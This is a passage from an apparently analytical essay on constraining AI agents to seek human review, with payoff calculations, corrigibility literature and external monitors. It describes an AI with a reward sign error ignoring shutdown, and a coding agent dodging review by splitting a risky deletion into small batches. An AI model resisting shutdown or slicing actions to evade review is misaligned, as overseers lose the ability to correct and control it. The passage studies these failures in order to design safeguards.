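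Like the off-switch models, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) finds that a robot with no uncertainty has reason to avoid a fallible supervisor when the robot's options are close in value.

### A constraint on acting alone

The remedy is to limit what the agent may conclude from its doubts about the overseer. *Doubt about attention may change how the agent seeks review, but it may not license acting without review.*

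An agent can apply this in two steps. It first assumes the overseer is careful, whatever the real overseer is like, and compares acting alone with sending a plain request. If the request is worth more, it rules out acting alone. It then uses its actual belief about the overseer to choose among the plain request, the request with evidence, the second reviewer and stopping.

In the overconfident case, the first step compares 16.81 with 9.80 and rules out acting, so the agent escalates. When the penalty for harm is only 40 points, the first step compares 16.85 with 17, and the agent may still act. The first step ignores both trust and attention, so the agent also cannot skip the request on the grounds that an overtrusting overseer would have approved it anyway.

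*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a similar approach, in which designers build agents to act as if some event, such as their own shutdown, were certain not to happen. This removes the agents' reason to prevent it. Under the rule here, the agent decides whether to seek review as if the overseer could not be inattentive, then accounts for possible inattention when deciding how to seek it.

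The constraint has to be separate from the sum of payoffs, because an agent with a mistaken sum would otherwise break the constraint to get a higher total. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with an AI that has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. If the AI decides for itself whether obeying a shutdown instruction is worthwhile, the faulty version ignores the instruction, and the human's expected payoff is negative whatever they do. If the designers hard-code obedience, the human can expect to gain 0.9 points. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a more general version, with separate scores in a strict order of priority. The agent uses the safety scores to rule out actions before it considers its task score, so no gain on the task can compensate for breaking a safety rule.

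Carey's hard-coded AI could still escape shutdown if it could avoid the situation in which the button worked. The coding agent could similarly avoid review by splitting up the deletion. Suppose it puts the risk at 1% and divides the rows into 25 batches, each with a twenty-fifth of the gain and the harm. Acting on a batch is worth 0.39 points, while asking a careful overseer about it is worth −0.29, because each request still subtracts a full point. The constraint would let every batch through, so it has to apply to the combined effect of the agent's commands, as Hossain and colleagues' approval screen does.

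### What the constraint costs

When the agent's estimate is right, the constraint makes it seek unnecessary review. At a true risk of 1% with nobody reading, escalating is worth 0.49 points less than acting. At a true risk of 5%, it is worth 33.55 points more. The constraint therefore improves the expected score if there is more than about a 1.4% chance that an agent claiming a 1% risk is really facing a 5% one. Coding agents have been overconfident enough to make the constraint worthwhile.

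The constraint loses more value when harms are moderate. If a bad deletion loses 100 points and the risk is 5%, acting alone is worth 14 points. Asking a careful overseer would be worth 16.55, so the constraint forbids acting alone even if nobody is reading. The agent's best remaining option is then a plain request, worth 13.06, which the overseer approves without reading. To prevent this, designers would have to add that a request counts as review only if the agent has good reason to think someone will read it. The agent would then escalate for 9.30 points, 4.70 less than acting alone, on each such decision.

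Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give this addition a formal basis. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it shuts down when told to, can always be shut down without harm, and ensures that the human is *vigilant*, meaning that the human requests a shutdown whenever the available information shows that continuing would be worse. They prove that such an agent never makes the human worse off on average than a neutral baseline. The plain request to an overseer who is not reading shows why vigilance is essential. The agent would obey a refusal, and stopping would do no harm, but the request still loses 29.69 points on average in the original case.

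Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. The robotics company Nuro, for example, runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the results in the morning. Under the constraint, an overnight agent with no second reviewer would have to leave the doubtful rows alone until morning. If the true risk was 1% and the work could not wait, leaving them alone would forgo 9.80 points. Carey and Everitt describe an alternative, an agent that reliably stops itself when it should, but this depends on the same judgement that the constraint is meant to back up.

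Escalation also shifts work to a second reviewer, who will tire too if sent every request that tired overseers might miss, and could then fall below the 80% catch rate that makes escalating worthwhile. So the constraint should not become a rule to ask about everything. Overman and Bayati give the example of an assistant that manages a smart lock for guests. The assistant earns about 21 points if it asks only at the two risky decisions, but loses 32 if it never asks and about 18 if it always asks.

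Software outside the agent should enforce the constraint, because agents sometimes recognise a harm and act anyway, as *SEAM* (2026) also found. But this can also prevent harmless tasks from being completed. Hossain and colleagues had their monitor block suspected violations and cases it could not assess. For one agent, unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 malicious runs, and completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. With incomplete records, the monitor had to block more, and the same agent completed only 77% of harmless tasks.

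Even a perfectly enforced constraint doesn't apply when the agent puts the chance of harm below 0.22%, because asking a careful overseer then no longer looks worthwhile. The constraint stops inattention from making overconfidence worse, but it doesn't correct the overconfidence itself. Asking the agent to look for faults helps somewhat. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, this cut GPT-5.2-Codex's average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30. A second AI model may add little, since in 87% of cases the three models agreed in advance on whether a task would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

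For its most dangerous commands, a company can set a minimum for the agent's estimate of the chance of harm. If the minimum for any production deletion were 0.3%, the agent would have to seek review under these payoffs, however sure it was that the rows were duplicates.
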